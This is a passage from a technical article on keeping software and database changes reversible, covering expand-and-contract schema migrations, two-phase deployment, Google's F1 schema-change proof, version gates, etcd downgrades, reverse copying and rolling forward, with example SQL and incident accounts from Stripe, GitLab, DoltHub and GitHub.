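SELECT FirstName, LastName FROM Users WHERE Id = 42;
```

Teams often control this switch with a feature flag, a setting that operators can change without a deployment. *Migrating bajillions of database records at Stripe* (Heaton, 2015) describes how Stripe moved merchants' legal details from two tables into a new one. Its engineers used a flag to switch reads to the new table, kept writing to the old tables, and let the system run for a few days. Because the old tables were still current, the engineers could have switched reads back by turning the flag off if they had found an inconsistency.

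In step 6, version D stops writing Name. If the column requires a value, the team first has to remove that rule, or version D will be unable to add users:

```sql
ALTER TABLE Users ALTER COLUMN Name DROP NOT NULL;
```

A reader pointed this out in a comment on Microsoft's article, and its author, Jerry Nixon, agreed. He preferred empty values to a default because a default could hide programs that still depend on the column.

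In step 7, the team removes the old column:

```sql
ALTER TABLE Users DROP COLUMN Name;
```

### The point of no return

The team can go back one version at any time before step 7, but how far back it can go changes along the way.

| Step | What a rollback would do | Data at risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Add columns | Version A is still running, and the team can drop the empty columns | None |
| 2. Dual write | Version A finds Name up to date, but its own writes leave the new columns outdated | The split between first and last names that users have entered, if the team drops the columns |
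| 3. Backfill | The team stops the job, and version B still reads Name | None |
| 4. Compare | Nothing in the data has changed | None |
| 5. Switch reads | Version B finds Name up to date | Anything Name cannot express |
| 6. Stop old writes | Version C still works, but versions A and B show outdated or blank names | Names added or changed since step 6, until someone rebuilds Name |
| 7. Drop Name | Version C fails because it writes to a column that no longer exists | Names that the backfill did not convert exactly |

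After step 6, operators can no longer safely roll back without extra work. Suppose Ben Cole changes his name to Ben Hart while version D is running. Name still contains "Ben Cole", and users who signed up under version D have no Name. If operators restore version B, it shows the wrong name for Ben and nothing for the new users. Operators can rebuild Name from the other two columns before the rollback, but on a large table this may take longer than they have during an outage. They can avoid the repair only if something has been copying new values back into Name since the switch.

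From step 6 on, versions A and B are unusable without a repair. Dropping the column in step 7 makes version C unusable too. Microsoft calls the removal of the column the irreversible step, but a team that treats step 7 as the dangerous one may rush through step 6, believing it can still go back to version A.

The point of no return comes earlier if users can enter data in the new structure that the old one can't represent. Hodgson (2023), in *Expand/Contract*, gives the example of a blogging service that replaces a yes/no column for whether a post is published with three values: draft, members and public. During the dual write, the new version has to save each members-only post as either published or unpublished in the old column. After a rollback, paid posts saved as published are visible to everyone, and those saved as unpublished are hidden from paying members. The team can avoid both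 problems by waiting to offer members-only posts until it no longer expects to roll back.

Prisma's *Using the expand and contract pattern for schema changes* warns that the same problem can arise as soon as reads switch to the new schema. In its example, a city's new playground table has a size column that the old table lacked. If the team keeps the new table during a rollback, the size data is kept, but the old code cannot use it.

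### Two-phase deployment for files and messages

A database table can hold an old and a new column side by side, but a file or message usually has one format. AWS describes a way to change that format, called two-phase deployment, with the example of a service that switches from saving data as XML to JSON. The first phase, Prepare, deploys version V2, which can read JSON but still writes XML. The second phase, Activate, deploys version V3, which writes JSON.

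| Version | Writes, W | Reads, R |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | XML | XML |
| V2 | XML | XML and JSON |
| V3 | JSON | XML and JSON |

Recall that a rollback needs W(new) ⊆ R(old).

- From V2 back to V1, W(V2) = {XML} and R(V1) = {XML}, so the condition holds.
- From V3 back to V2, W(V3) = {JSON} and R(V2) = {XML, JSON}, so the condition holds.
- From V3 back to V1, W(V3) = {JSON} and R(V1) = {XML}, so the condition fails.

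Operators can therefore undo each phase separately, but they cannot undo both at once. To return from V3 to V1, they would first have to go back to V2 and convert every JSON file to XML. This is true even if only a few servers reached V3 before the rollback, because those servers have already saved some JSON.

Amazon's engineers usually wait a few days between the phases and call this wait the bake period. Once V3 has written JSON, V2 is the oldest version they can return to, so they need to find any faults in V2 while V1 is still available. A team that deploys both phases on the same afternoon can still undo the second, but it has had almost no time to learn whether V2 is safe to roll back to.

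They also check that every server has received V2 before they start the second phase. A deployment can miss a server, as Knight Capital's did with one of its eight. Many deployment tools report success once a minimum number of servers is healthy, so one server may still be running V1 and unable to read JSON. When Pokkunuri coordinated a protocol change across the many services that make up DynamoDB, he verified every server after each phase.

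A Prepare phase would have prevented an incident at GitLab. New code saved a setting for parallel jobs as a structured record instead of a number. The servers that saved the setting finished updating in 8 or 21 minutes, depending on their type, but the servers that passed it on to users' jobs took 54. For the 33 to 46 minutes in between, old servers passed on the record instead of the number, and users' builds failed. GitLab notes that a feature flag turned on only after the deployment finished would have avoided this. Such a flag separates Prepare from Activate without a second deployment.

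The same method works for changes in timing. In AWS's heartbeat example, servers at first close a connection after five seconds without a signal. In the Prepare phase, every server starts waiting ten seconds but still sends a signal every five. In the Activate phase, the servers start sending one every ten.

V3 still has to read XML until a backfill has rewritten every old file. If operators return to V2 after that backfill, V2 starts writing XML again, so they have to repeat the backfill before removing the XML reader. AWS recommends counting how often programs read or write each format version, which shows whether old files are still in use. If old readers ignore fields they don't know and keep them when saving, adding a field doesn't need two phases.

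### The F1 result

Rae, Rollins and colleagues at Google (2013) proved mathematically, in *Online, Asynchronous Schema Change in F1*, that a database can change its schema in steps of this kind without corrupting its data. F1 was the database that held the data for Google's advertising business. Hundreds of F1 servers shared one store of data, and each kept its own copy of the schema in memory. Google had no reliable list of which servers were running, so it could not switch them all to a new schema at once.

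Running servers with the old and new schemas at the same time could corrupt data even in a routine change. Suppose the new schema adds an index, a lookup structure that lets the database find rows by the value of a column. A server with the new schema inserts a row and a matching index entry. A server with the old schema then deletes the row but leaves the index entry behind, because its schema doesn't include the index. Queries that use the index now return a row that no longer exists, and the error persists after every server has switched to the new schema.

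F1 avoids this with two intermediate states. Servers treat a delete-only index as something to clean up. They remove its entries when rows are deleted or changed, but never add any. Servers keep a write-only index fully up to date for all new changes, but no query reads from it. A new index goes through these stages:

absent → delete-only → write-only → backfill → public

Each pair of neighboring states can coexist. While some servers treat the index as absent and others as delete-only, no server adds entries, so none can be left behind. Once some servers reach write-only, they start adding entries, but the servers still in delete-only can already delete them. After the backfill, the index is complete, and servers in the write-only and public states both keep it complete.

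Skipping a state breaks this. If some servers treat the index as absent while others treat it as write-only, the deleted row from the example leaves its entry behind. If some treat it as delete-only while others treat it as public, a row inserted by a delete-only server gets no index entry, so searches on the public servers miss it. Optional columns need only the delete-only state, because a missing value is not an error.

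Rae and colleagues call a change between schemas S1 and S2 safe if, starting from any database consistent with both, every operation by a server using either schema leaves the database consistent with the other. The definition is symmetric, so a change that is safe in one direction is also safe in the other. They prove that adding or removing a table, column or index in a single step is never safe, but that a sequence of safe steps with at most one pass over the data can always make the same change.

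Despite the symmetry, operators still have to clean up when they go back. To remove an index, F1 goes through the states in reverse and deletes the remaining entries before the index becomes absent. An operator returning from V3 to V1 has to convert the JSON files for the same reason. The proof also covers only the structure of the data. It guarantees that no index entry points to a deleted row, but not that a backfill put the right text in a column.

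F1 enforces the rule on neighboring versions with time limits. Each server holds a lease on its schema, typically for several minutes, and must reread the current schema to renew it. A server that cannot renew its lease shuts itself down. Google publishes at most one new schema per lease period, so no server can be more than one version behind. The storage system also rejects writes that arrive after their schema's lease has expired. A schema change that doesn't require a pass over the data takes 10 to 20 minutes. The engineers decided against allowing more versions at once because they thought the extra complexity would bring little benefit.

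Working out the theory also exposed two subtle bugs in Google's production system. Others adopted the design. CockroachDB (2015), a design document for a distributed database, uses the same states for indexes and columns, forbids jumping between delete-only and public in either direction, and allows only two active versions.

An ordinary application team can have the same problem when, like Stripe, it moves data to a separate table. During the rolling update to the dual-writing version, a new server may create a record in both tables, and an old server may then delete it from only the old table. Unless the database removes related rows itself, the team first needs a release that deletes from both tables but still writes new data only to the old one. The Name example doesn't need this extra release, because deleting a user removes all the columns together.

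### Where the steps go wrong

A backfill script that reads rows and saves the results later can overwrite newer data:

1. The script reads "Ana Lopez".
2. Ana changes her name to Ana Ruiz, and the dual write updates all three columns.
3. The script saves "Ana" and "Lopez" in the new columns.

The UPDATE statement in step 3 of the migration avoids this, because the database checks and changes each row in one operation. When the data goes to a different table, Keleher recommends that the backfill skip any row the dual write has already created. But if a user deletes an account after the backfill has read it, the backfill will insert it again unless the dual write has left a marker recording the deletion. F1's backfill similarly skips any row that users have changed since the backfill began.

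Some teams synchronize the columns with a trigger, a rule that the database runs automatically on every write. At GitLab, a trigger copied an old column into its replacement. This worked for old servers, which updated only the old column. New servers updated only the new column, and the trigger overwrote it with the old column's outdated value. The new code should have written both columns.

Prisma's *Expand-and-contract migrations* shows how tools now automate parts of the work, and how easily a step can be left out. Its example replaces a published/unpublished column for blog posts with a status column. The tool adds the new column and backfills it in a single transaction, then checks that no published post has the wrong status. But the application then switches directly from one column to the other, without a dual write. If an old server publishes a post after the backfill, the post keeps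 the default status, "Draft", and the new code treats it as unpublished. After a rollback, the old code likewise treats posts published through the new column as unpublished, so rolling back is unsafe after the new version's first write.

Even a complete migration can convert rows badly. Prisma's guide to the pattern gives the example "Juan Carlos Ferdinand Garcia". The backfill above saves "Juan" as the first name and everything else as the last name, which is probably wrong. The comparison in step 4 would not detect this, because it only checks for missing text and the two parts still join up to the original. Only a person can judge whether the split is right, and in some cases only the person named. The team can check a sample of unusual names by hand, or ask users to confirm theirs.

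Reports, exports and scheduled scripts that the team does not know about are harder to plan for, and they may read the Name column directly. Microsoft suggests searching the database's record of recent queries, and leaving the column in place for a while after step 6 to see whether anything fails. But a report that reads Name after step 6 may print outdated names instead of failing. According to Heaton, Stripe's engineers logged every use of the old fields and removed the temporary code after two to seven days without an entry. A check that short could miss a report that runs once a month.

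In *Backward compatible database changes*, written for the database company PlanetScale, Barnett suggests renaming the old column before deleting it. Any program still reading the column then gets an error, but no data is lost, and the team can reverse the change by restoring the name. Microsoft argues against a similar technique, withdrawing permission to read the column, because a forgotten program is then discovered only when it causes an outage. Renaming has the same drawback, so it makes sense only after the logs have shown no reads of the column for a full reporting cycle, when a brief error is better than a deletion that nobody can undo.

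Many migrations also stop before the end. Hodgson has seen several teams struggle to finish, because users get the benefit once reads have switched over and the remaining cleanup competes with other work. Until the cleanup is done, every write updates both structures, and new colleagues may not know which one to trust. Coffee on the Keyboard's *Sliding Windows of Compatibility* describes the same difficulty for changes inside a program. While both ways of calling a function work, people keep adding calls in the old style, for example when someone returns from vacation and merges work that predates the change. The article recommends a counter or warning for each old-style call, so the team can watch the number fall to zero.

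### The cost, and the case for downtime

Splitting one column takes three deployments, three schema changes and a backfill. Waiting three days after each of versions B, C and D adds nine days. Hodgson estimates that a practiced team that can deploy at any time could finish in an hour or two, while a team that deploys every two weeks would need a month or two. A one-hour migration can keep old and new servers compatible, but it is too short to uncover faults like the one in Stripe's 2019 database upgrade, which surfaced after three months. A very fast migration therefore gives up much of the protection against a late rollback.

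The temporary code also takes work. In Heaton's account, Stripe's data was fully in the new table about halfway through the phases. The engineers then had to find all uses of the old fields in the code, change them one property at a time, and untangle a mechanism that saved several records whenever a program saved one. Heaton calls that mechanism by far the most awkward part of the process.

Users may also notice slower writes during schema changes. Rae and colleagues analyzed 19 changes at Google over about ten weeks and found that the median write took 179 milliseconds during a change, up 67 percent from the normal 107. Median query times rose by only 3.5 percent.

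A team that can stop the service has a simpler option. It shuts everything down, converts the data, installs the new version and restarts. Old and new code never run together, so the team needs no dual writes or temporary versions. Hodgson advises teams that can do this to consider it. The team can restore a backup without losing data only until the service reopens, so it has to find any faults by testing during the shutdown, while users wait.

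Some services cannot stop. Google would not lock even a single column, because any downtime in its advertising database cost it revenue. Stopping the servers also does not help if the old code runs on users' phones or in other companies' software. GitLab keeps each monthly release compatible with the next for customers who want to upgrade without interruption, while customers who skip releases accept some downtime.

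Downtime is the better choice for a small internal application that nobody uses at night. Expand and contract is worth the extra work when a service has to stay open, or when a fault might take days to appear. *Living Databases* (2026) argues that because schema changes remain disruptive, developers settle for small additions that leave the schema unintuitive and poorly organized over time, which researchers call database decay. The paper also describes experimental systems that would automate more of the work. One of them, BullFrog, converts old rows only when a query needs them, and can let old applications keep using the old schema if the change is compatible with it.

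### Rehearsing the way back

A plan for reversible steps can still contain a mistake, so Amazon tests each change in both directions. The test described by AWS has three stages:

1. Engineers deploy the new version to about half of the servers, so that both versions run together.
2. They complete the deployment.
3. They roll it back in the same gradual way until every server runs the old version.

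Each stage lasts long enough for every interface, background process and scheduled job to run at least once. During each stage, the test creates records and reads them back in quick succession to imitate real traffic. The third stage tests the direction that most upgrade testing leaves out.

Amazon learned some of the details from tests that had passed when they should have failed. In one case, each service in the test environment had a single server, so two versions never ran at the same time. In another, the environment had several servers, but engineers updated them all at once to save time. In both cases the change then caused errors in production. Amazon's test environments now run each service on several servers across data centers, with the same deployment settings as production.

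Before every deployment, the DynamoDB team runs upgrade and downgrade tests on each component, then deliberately rolls the software back and runs functional tests on it. The team reports that this has caught problems that would have made a real rollback difficult.

For the Name column, a team would rehearse going from A to B and back, B to C and back, and C to D and back, and all three tests should pass. Amazon counts a test as successful if it produces no errors or unexpected behavior, but an outdated name produces no error, so the test also has to compare values. It could add a user under the new version, change the user's name, roll back, and check which name the old version shows. If the team runs the same test from D back to B, it will find the wrong name before customers see it.

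## Keeping a way back after new data has been written

In the Name example, versions A and B became unusable at step 6, when version D stopped updating the old column. A rollback after such a step needs data that the old code can read. Engineers can provide it by keeping upgraded software from writing the new format until an operator confirms the upgrade, having the newer software convert its data before the old version runs again, or copying every new write back to the old structure.

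### Version gates

A version gate is a switch that stops upgraded software from writing new formats until an operator confirms, or finalizes, the upgrade. It does the same job as Amazon's two-phase deployment but needs only one release, because the second phase is a command. This suits databases and other software that customers install themselves, since the developers cannot control when each customer deploys.

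Apache Ozone, a distributed storage system, compares the newest disk layout version that its software supports with the layout version written on the disk (Rose, 2022, *Inside an Apache Ozone Upgrade*).

| Layout on disk | State | New features | Downgrade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older than the software's | Not finalized | Blocked | Allowed |
| Same as the software's | Finalized | Available | Not allowed |
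| Newer than the software's | Software does not start | None | None |

Suppose the disks use layout 0 and operators install a release that supports layout 3. Until they finalize the upgrade, the cluster runs the new code but rejects any request that would write a newer layout. For example, it rejects requests for erasure coding, which splits data into fragments and adds extra ones for rebuilding any that are lost. Ordinary requests work as before. If the new release causes problems, operators can reinstall the old one. After finalization, the disks use layout 3 and the old release no longer starts.

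The gate works only if developers block every request that could write the new format. In Ozone, they mark each such request with the layout version it needs, and shared code blocks it when necessary. Rose argues that checks scattered through the program would be easier to get wrong. In HDFS, a gap in the gate let a NameNode write log entries in the new layout before finalization, and the NameNode then could not read them.

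A gate also leaves the new features untested in production. Before finalization, operators learn whether the new code handles existing work, but a fault in erasure coding would appear only afterward, when they can no longer downgrade. Google's faulty quota check stayed hidden for two weeks in 2025 for a similar reason. Operators can reduce this risk by finalizing a test cluster first and using the new features there.

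### MongoDB's missing transition

In the MongoDB database, the gate is a setting called the feature compatibility version. After installing new software, an operator raises this setting with a command, and the database passes through a state called "upgrading". According to an issue in MongoDB's public tracker, its engineers had designed this state to be brief and unable to fail, so they built no transition from it back to the earlier version.

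With release 8.0, MongoDB's developers also used the command to make customers remove data in formats that MongoDB no longer supported. One was a form of time-series collection that the developers had thought could not exist, and the other came from a test version of an encryption feature. If the command found such data, it returned an error and left the database in the "upgrading" state. Backups and restores did not work in that state, so an operator could be unable either to go back through the gate or to restore from a backup.

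The engineer who reported the problem considered adding the missing transition and having the database take it after any error. This would not fully repair backups, because restoring a snapshot upgrades its compatibility version without human help. The engineer instead proposed that an upgrade should never fail because of old data. The database would convert the data or move it to a "lost and found" area, as disk repair tools do with stray files. The tracker lists the issue as unresolved.

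### Control-plane rollback in Kubernetes

Kubernetes had no such gate when Reddit's cluster failed in 2023. The design proposal *KEP-4330* (2023) adds one to the control plane, the programs that manage a cluster. An operator can install version 1.31 and set its emulated version to 1.30. The cluster then offers the features of 1.30, including any that 1.31 removed, and stores its data in formats that 1.30 can read.

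Kubernetes writes stored data in the newest format that every version in a set range can read. The range runs from the oldest version it must stay compatible with to the one after the emulated version. In the notation used earlier, this is the newest format in R(u) ∩ … ∩ R(v), where u and v are the ends of the range. The rollback condition then holds for every version in the range.

Emulation requires maintainers to keep old implementations and removed features in the code for several more releases, and to run earlier releases' tests against the new one. It does not reproduce old bugs or old performance, and it excludes alpha (early experimental) features.

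The proposal still lists the work as alpha, with stable status once planned for version 1.34, and Red Hat's *Emulation/min-compatibility handling for skip-level updates* also calls it alpha. The manual for Kubernetes describes the setting as available since version 1.32. Cloud providers have moved faster:

- **Google's GKE.** From version 1.33, customers can hold an upgraded cluster in emulation for between six hours and seven days, according to Fan and Zhou, in *Introducing two-step control plane minor upgrades with rollback safety*. In their sample output, the upgrade and the rollback each took about eight minutes. If the customer does nothing, GKE completes the upgrade when the time runs out, and a rollback is no longer possible.
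- **Amazon's EKS.** AWS (2026) announced on 2 July that customers could roll back within seven days of an upgrade. EKS keeps all stored data and leaves the new features on, so customers have to remove any objects that depend on them before rolling back. AWS's *Best Practices for Cluster Version Rollback* advises against using version-specific features during the seven days.
- **Microsoft's AKS.** It can roll back only groups of worker machines, according to InfoQ's *Amazon EKS Adds Kubernetes Version Rollback Within 7 Days of an Upgrade* (2026).

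Red Hat plans a two-step upgrade like GKE's for its Kubernetes product, OpenShift, and wants to prevent clusters from staying in emulation for long.

GKE's customers wait for new features, while EKS's customers get them at once but may have to clean up incompatible objects before rolling back. EKS checks for these objects before a rollback, but AWS's *Roll back a cluster to a previous Kubernetes version* warns that the check covers only that moment. A program that creates a new-style object a minute later can still cause problems. If customers override the check, the incompatible objects stay in storage after the rollback.

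### Converting data for a downgrade

If the new format is already in use, the newer software can convert its data to a format the older version can read before operators reinstall that version. etcd, the database that stores a Kubernetes cluster's state, does this. It usually runs as three or five copies, called members, which accept a change only when a majority agrees. Each member has a database file and a log of recent changes that it replays after a restart.

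Before version 3.6, operators had no safe way to downgrade data that a newer version had touched, according to Google's *Empowering etcd Reliability* (2024). Version 3.6, which came out in May 2025, was the first to fully support downgrades, as etcd announced. The procedure has five steps:

1. The operator enables a downgrade to the previous minor version. Larger jumps need a separate offline tool.
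2. All members, still running the newer software, switch to the older version's protocol. They turn off newer features and fields, so the older version can read every entry they now add to the log.
3. Earlier log entries may still contain newer fields. Once a member has applied them and saved a snapshot, it no longer needs to read them after a restart.
4. etcd deletes the newer fields from the database file and lowers the version number there.
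5. The operator checks that number on every member, then replaces the software one member at a time, starting with the members that are not the leader.

Writers change before readers, which is the usual safe order. Kafka's developers rejected a similar conversion at shutdown because of unfinished transactions, but etcd converts while the cluster is running, so it can wait until old log entries are no longer needed. Until the last member has changed, the operator can cancel the downgrade and reinstall the newer software on the members that have already changed.

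Settings may also need converting. The etcd guide to downgrading from 3.6 to 3.5 lists 15 settings that 3.5 lacks, others that have a different name in 3.5, and three with different defaults. Downgrading from 3.7 to 3.6 requires no such changes.

There is little public evidence of how downgrades perform in production. etcd's guide includes a run from July 2026 in which a cluster went from 3.7 to 3.6 about 21 seconds after the operator took a backup. But its three members ran on one machine, held 98 kilobytes each and had been upgraded from 3.6 shortly before. The run shows that the procedure works, but not how long it takes on a large cluster with months of newer data.

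Since the 3.6 release, the documented problems have been with upgrades. Version 3.5 kept the member list in two stores and relied on the older store, while 3.6 relies on the newer one. In some clusters the two lists disagreed. After the upgrade, members that operators had removed long ago could reappear, and the cluster stopped working until operators removed them again, as etcd reported. An earlier fix for bad membership data, released in version 3.5.20, had missed some cases, according to etcd's *Follow Up*, and further fixes followed in 3.5.24 and 3.5.26. Version 3.5.26 copies the list in the older store over the one in the newer store before the upgrade. Comparing the two lists before switching, as in step 4 of expand and contract, could have exposed the difference.

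The new downgrade procedure could not easily rescue these clusters, because it requires a healthy cluster. Any conversion of this kind works only if the newer software runs well enough to rewrite its own data, which Cassandra 4.0 could not have done in the upgrade where it failed to start.

Maintaining a path back also slows cleanup. Version 3.7 of etcd no longer needs the older store to start, but it still writes snapshots in the old format for compatibility. The developers plan to stop writing them in 3.8.

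### Reverse copying

Engineers can avoid converting data at the last minute by keeping the old structure up to date after traffic has left it. Stripe does this when it moves portions of its data, called chunks, between the more than 2,000 shards of its document database:

1. It loads a snapshot of the chunk into the target shard.
2. A copying service replays on the target every change made on the source since the snapshot. The service also copies changes in the opposite direction.
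3. Stripe compares snapshots of the two copies.
4. The source stops accepting requests for the chunk, the service copies the last changes across, and Stripe redirects traffic to the target. This takes less than two seconds, and requests that fail in the meantime succeed when the application retries them.
5. New changes on the target continue to flow back to the source, so engineers can return traffic there if something goes wrong.
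6. Stripe deletes the chunk from the source, which closes the way back.

Stripe's service tags the changes it writes so that it can skip them. Otherwise, a change copied to the source would appear in the source's change log, and the service would copy it back to the target, creating an endless loop.

Stripe has also used this system to move data to a later version of MongoDB without going through the versions in between. Because the service copies individual changes rather than files, an older server saves each change in its own format and never has to open the newer version's files. The older server still has to support the values and operations it receives.

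Both shards have to store the chunk and process its writes until step 6. The reverse copy also runs slightly behind. If the target takes 2,000 writes per second and the copy is three seconds late, an abrupt switch back would leave 6,000 writes missing from the source. Some would arrive later and could overwrite newer values. Before switching back, engineers need to pause traffic and wait for the remaining changes, as in step 4, but this may be impossible if the target has crashed.

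Some tools apply the same idea to schema changes. Vitess, which runs MySQL databases across many servers, can keep the original table after a change and bring it up to date before swapping it back. PlanetScale, a database company that builds on Vitess, gives customers a limited time to revert a schema change. With pgroll, a migration tool for PostgreSQL, developers write conversions between the old and new schemas in both directions, and the tool uses triggers to apply them until the migration is complete.

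A team can also write such a trigger by hand. In the Name example, it would keep the old column current after version D stops writing it:

```sql
CREATE FUNCTION copy_name_back() RETURNS trigger AS $$
BEGIN
  NEW.Name := concat_ws(' ', NEW.FirstName,
                        NULLIF(NEW.LastName, ''));
  RETURN NEW;
END $$ LANGUAGE plpgsql;

CREATE TRIGGER copy_name_back
BEFORE INSERT OR UPDATE OF FirstName, LastName ON Users
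FOR EACH ROW WHEN (NEW.FirstName IS NOT NULL)
EXECUTE FUNCTION copy_name_back();
```

When Ben Cole becomes Ben Hart under version D, the trigger updates Name in the same operation. If operators then restore version B, it shows the right name for Ben and for everyone who has signed up since. The WHEN condition keeps the trigger from blanking the names of users added by version A, which fills in only Name. The trigger moves the point of no return from step 6 to step 7. The team has to remove the trigger before dropping the column, or every later change to a name will fail.

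### Values the old structure cannot hold

Two names can always be joined into text that fits the old column, but some other values have no equivalent there. In Hodgson's blogging service, the old column records only whether a post is published, while the new one can also mark it as members-only. Each method deals with members-only posts at a different time.

| Method | What happens to a members-only post |
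|---|---|
| Version gate | Authors cannot create one until the operator finalizes the upgrade, and after that the old version cannot return |
| Downgrade conversion | The software has to turn it into a published or unpublished post when the downgrade begins |
| Reverse copying | The copier has to make that choice whenever an author saves the post, while the new column keeps the exact value |

Conversion and reverse copying both need a rule for values the old version can't represent, and the team should choose a rule whose mistakes it can correct. The team can later restore posts that the rule hid, but it can't undo showing paid work to everyone. Before a downgrade conversion, the team can also save the exact values in a separate table that the old version ignores, then restore them at the next upgrade. etcd's downgrade procedure deletes newer fields, so their contents survive only in a backup.

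Sometimes no rule can convert a new value into a reasonable old one. If the old column accepts only numbers and a user sets a price to "on request", the copier can stop or skip the row. If it stops, every later change is missing too, and the team can no longer roll back safely, though nothing in the application shows this. If it skips the row, only that price is out of date. The team needs an alarm on the copier's delay and a count of skipped rows, which together show what a rollback would lose.

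### HDFS after a rolling upgrade

HDFS can avoid conversion by returning its data to the state before the upgrade. Operators still have to return every part of the system to the same moment. Cloudera's *Step 2*, from the documentation of a company that sells Hadoop software, describes a rollback in which they did not:

1. A program writes part of a file and asks HDFS to make it durable. The NameNode records the file's state at that point.
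2. A rolling upgrade restarts the DataNodes, the servers that store the contents, and interrupts the writing.
3. The program continues and closes the file. The DataNodes raise the file's generation stamp, a counter that distinguishes newer versions of a block of data from older ones.
4. Operators roll back the upgrade.

The NameNode returned to its earlier records, but the DataNodes kept the higher stamps. The NameNode then found data newer than its records and remained in safe mode, in which it accepts no changes. The blocks were intact, but the file still contained readable text written during and after the upgrade, which the rollback should have removed.

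Testing a rollback on an idle cluster would not reveal this fault, which occurs only if a program is writing a file during the upgrade. Teams should therefore keep long-running work going throughout the test.

### Refusing to open newer data

Safe mode prevented writes to the HDFS cluster, but it also stopped the NameNode from acting on records that did not match the stored data. Some software does not start at all on data from a newer version. Ozone does not start when the layout on disk is newer than its own. etcd 3.5 cannot start on data from 3.6, so an operator who goes back to 3.5 by changing only the software gets an error.

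An error at startup is often safer than loading data incompletely, because it leaves the data as it was. The HDFS release that lost every file had loaded an old file-system image incompletely. If it had rejected the image, the operators would have had an outage but could still have recovered the files.

etcd has a further reason to refuse. All members replay the same log and have to reach the same result. If an older member ignored a field that it did not know, its data could differ from the others' without any error. Google describes etcd's strict version rule as a way to keep older software from misinterpreting newer files.

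A member that refuses to start reduces the cluster's availability. In a cluster of three, the other two still form a majority, but if the operator then replaces another, the cluster can no longer accept changes. Replacing one member at a time and stopping at the first refusal keeps the service running.

The program also has to read the version number and decide whether it can continue before it opens any files for writing. Cassandra 4.0 checked only after it had written log files that the old version could not read.

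If a program can isolate the data it cannot read, it can refuse only the requests for that data, which is less disruptive. When an old Ozone client requests an erasure-coded file, the server looks up how the file is stored and tells the user to upgrade the client. Other files remain available. A program can also discard cache entries in an unknown format, as long as the backend can handle the extra load.

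Automated rollbacks can stop for the same reason. dc-tec's *Repair rollback failures without forcing a downgrade* covers a program that manages clusters of OpenBao, a store for passwords and keys. The program blocks downgrades and halts a rollback if it cannot repair the agreement between cluster members. The operator can then retry after a temporary fault, pause the automation and repair the cluster by hand, or restore a snapshot. To resume the rollback, the operator must enter a code from the cluster's status. Each failure gets a new code, so approving one retry does not approve the next.

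## Rolling forward: fixing the fault instead of going back

When the old version will not open the data, and operators can neither convert the data nor accept losing it, they have to repair the service with newer software. Alibaba Cloud's *Rollback*, a guide for customers, describes rolling forward as making a further change that takes the service to a new state equivalent to the one before the faulty change. Alibaba Cloud recommends this when a migration or protocol change has already reached live data and nobody can cleanly undo it. It also tells engineers to choose between rolling back and rolling forward before they make a change.

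A roll-forward can take four forms, and engineers often combine them.

| Form | What engineers do | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected release | Fix the code or configuration and deploy the result | Users wait while engineers find, build and deploy the fix |
| Feature switched off | Turn off the faulty part and keep the rest of the release | Someone must have built the switch beforehand |
| Patched old version | Teach the earlier version to read the new format, then deploy it | Users lose the release's other changes |
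| Data repair | Correct or rebuild the records that the fault damaged | It does not stop new damage |

Turning off the faulty code with a switch is usually the fastest fix. Google's "red button" stopped the faulty quota check in June 2025 without a new release. Patching the old version suits cases like Pokkunuri's compression example, in which the earlier version could not read compressed records. The team could add decompression to that version and deploy it. The patched version would be equivalent to the one Amazon deploys in its Prepare phase, but the team would be building it during the incident.

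### What a code fix leaves in the database

A corrected release stops the fault from damaging more records but does not repair those already damaged. These can cause harm long after engineers have fixed the bug, as a customer of the database company DoltHub found in August 2026. DoltHub's *Post-mortem*, published the following month, describes what happened to the customer's data in Doltgres, a PostgreSQL-compatible database with version control.

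Doltgres stores large values, such as long texts, outside their row. The row holds the address of each such value and ends with a list of all these addresses. Backups use the list to decide which values to copy, and garbage collection, which frees disk space, uses it to decide which values to keep. In April 2025 Doltgres began storing some types of value inside or outside the row depending on their size, and a bug left the addresses of these values off the list. Neither backups nor garbage collection worked in Doltgres yet, so the developers had no early sign of the mistake.

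They found and fixed the bug on 30 April 2026, and releases from May onward wrote correct lists, but rows from the previous year still had incomplete lists. The customer was already running version 0.57.3, which had the fix, and made a backup before upgrading to 1.2.0. The new version immediately started automatic garbage collection, which deleted every value that was missing from its row's list.

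Queries on some tables began to fail. Someone reinstalled the earlier version, but the values were gone. A new server restored from the backup had the same errors, because the backup had skipped the same values. DoltHub's engineers repaired the tables so that queries ran again, but could not recover the lost values and replaced them with empty ones. The customer lost a small part of the database, though in some smaller tables every row lost at least one value.

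Between May and August the missing values were still on the customer's disk, so a program that rebuilt the lists could have saved them. DoltHub has since written one. From version 1.3.0, Doltgres also scans its data when it first starts and will not run if it finds affected rows. If customers cannot upgrade yet, DoltHub tells them to copy the whole data directory and not to collect garbage or restore a backup. Most customers run Doltgres on their own servers, and DoltHub has no way to contact them.

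Repair is easier if the right value can be worked out from other data. Take the earlier example of a faulty release that saves every discounted price as zero. If the table also holds the list price and the discount, the team can recalculate the price once the corrected release is running:

```sql
UPDATE Items
SET SalePrice = round(ListPrice * (100 - Discount) / 100.0, 2)
WHERE SalePrice = 0
  AND Discount BETWEEN 1 AND 99
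  AND UpdatedAt >= '2026-03-02 09:00';
```

The first condition skips prices that someone has already corrected, and the second skips items that are meant to be free. The third limits the repair to rows saved since the faulty release went out. It sets no end time because staff may have edited an item's description since then, which changes the row's saved time but leaves the zero price in place. Before running the update, the team should count the matching rows and copy them to another table in case the repair is wrong.

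Without the list price, the team would have to recover the old values from a backup or a change log. Either way, the repair doesn't fix orders that customers have already placed at a price of zero, so someone has to decide whether to honor them.

### GitHub, 21 October 2018

Engineers can also choose to go forward because going back would leave much more data to repair. GitHub's *October 21 post-incident analysis* (2018) describes such a choice. The company faced the same problem as a team whose blue and green environments have separate databases, although it had not released faulty software.

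At 22:52 UTC, maintenance work cut the connection between GitHub's East Coast network hub and its main data center for 43 seconds. The program that manages GitHub's database clusters then moved the primaries to the West Coast. When the connection returned, applications began writing there. But the East Coast servers had accepted writes that had not reached the West Coast, so each site now held data that the other lacked.

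By the time the engineers understood this, the West Coast had more than 30 minutes of new writes. Making the East Coast primary again would have put them all at risk. The engineers decided to keep the West Coast data and rebuild the East Coast databases from it, although they knew that the site would be barely usable for many people in the meantime. GitHub's applications ran on the East Coast, and most did not work properly when each database call had to cross the country. The engineers also paused GitHub Pages builds and webhooks, the automatic messages that GitHub sends to other services.

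The recovery took far longer than the 43-second fault:

- The engineers restored the East Coast databases from backups, which took hours because there were several terabytes to transfer and load. GitHub tested this procedure daily but had never needed it for an entire cluster.
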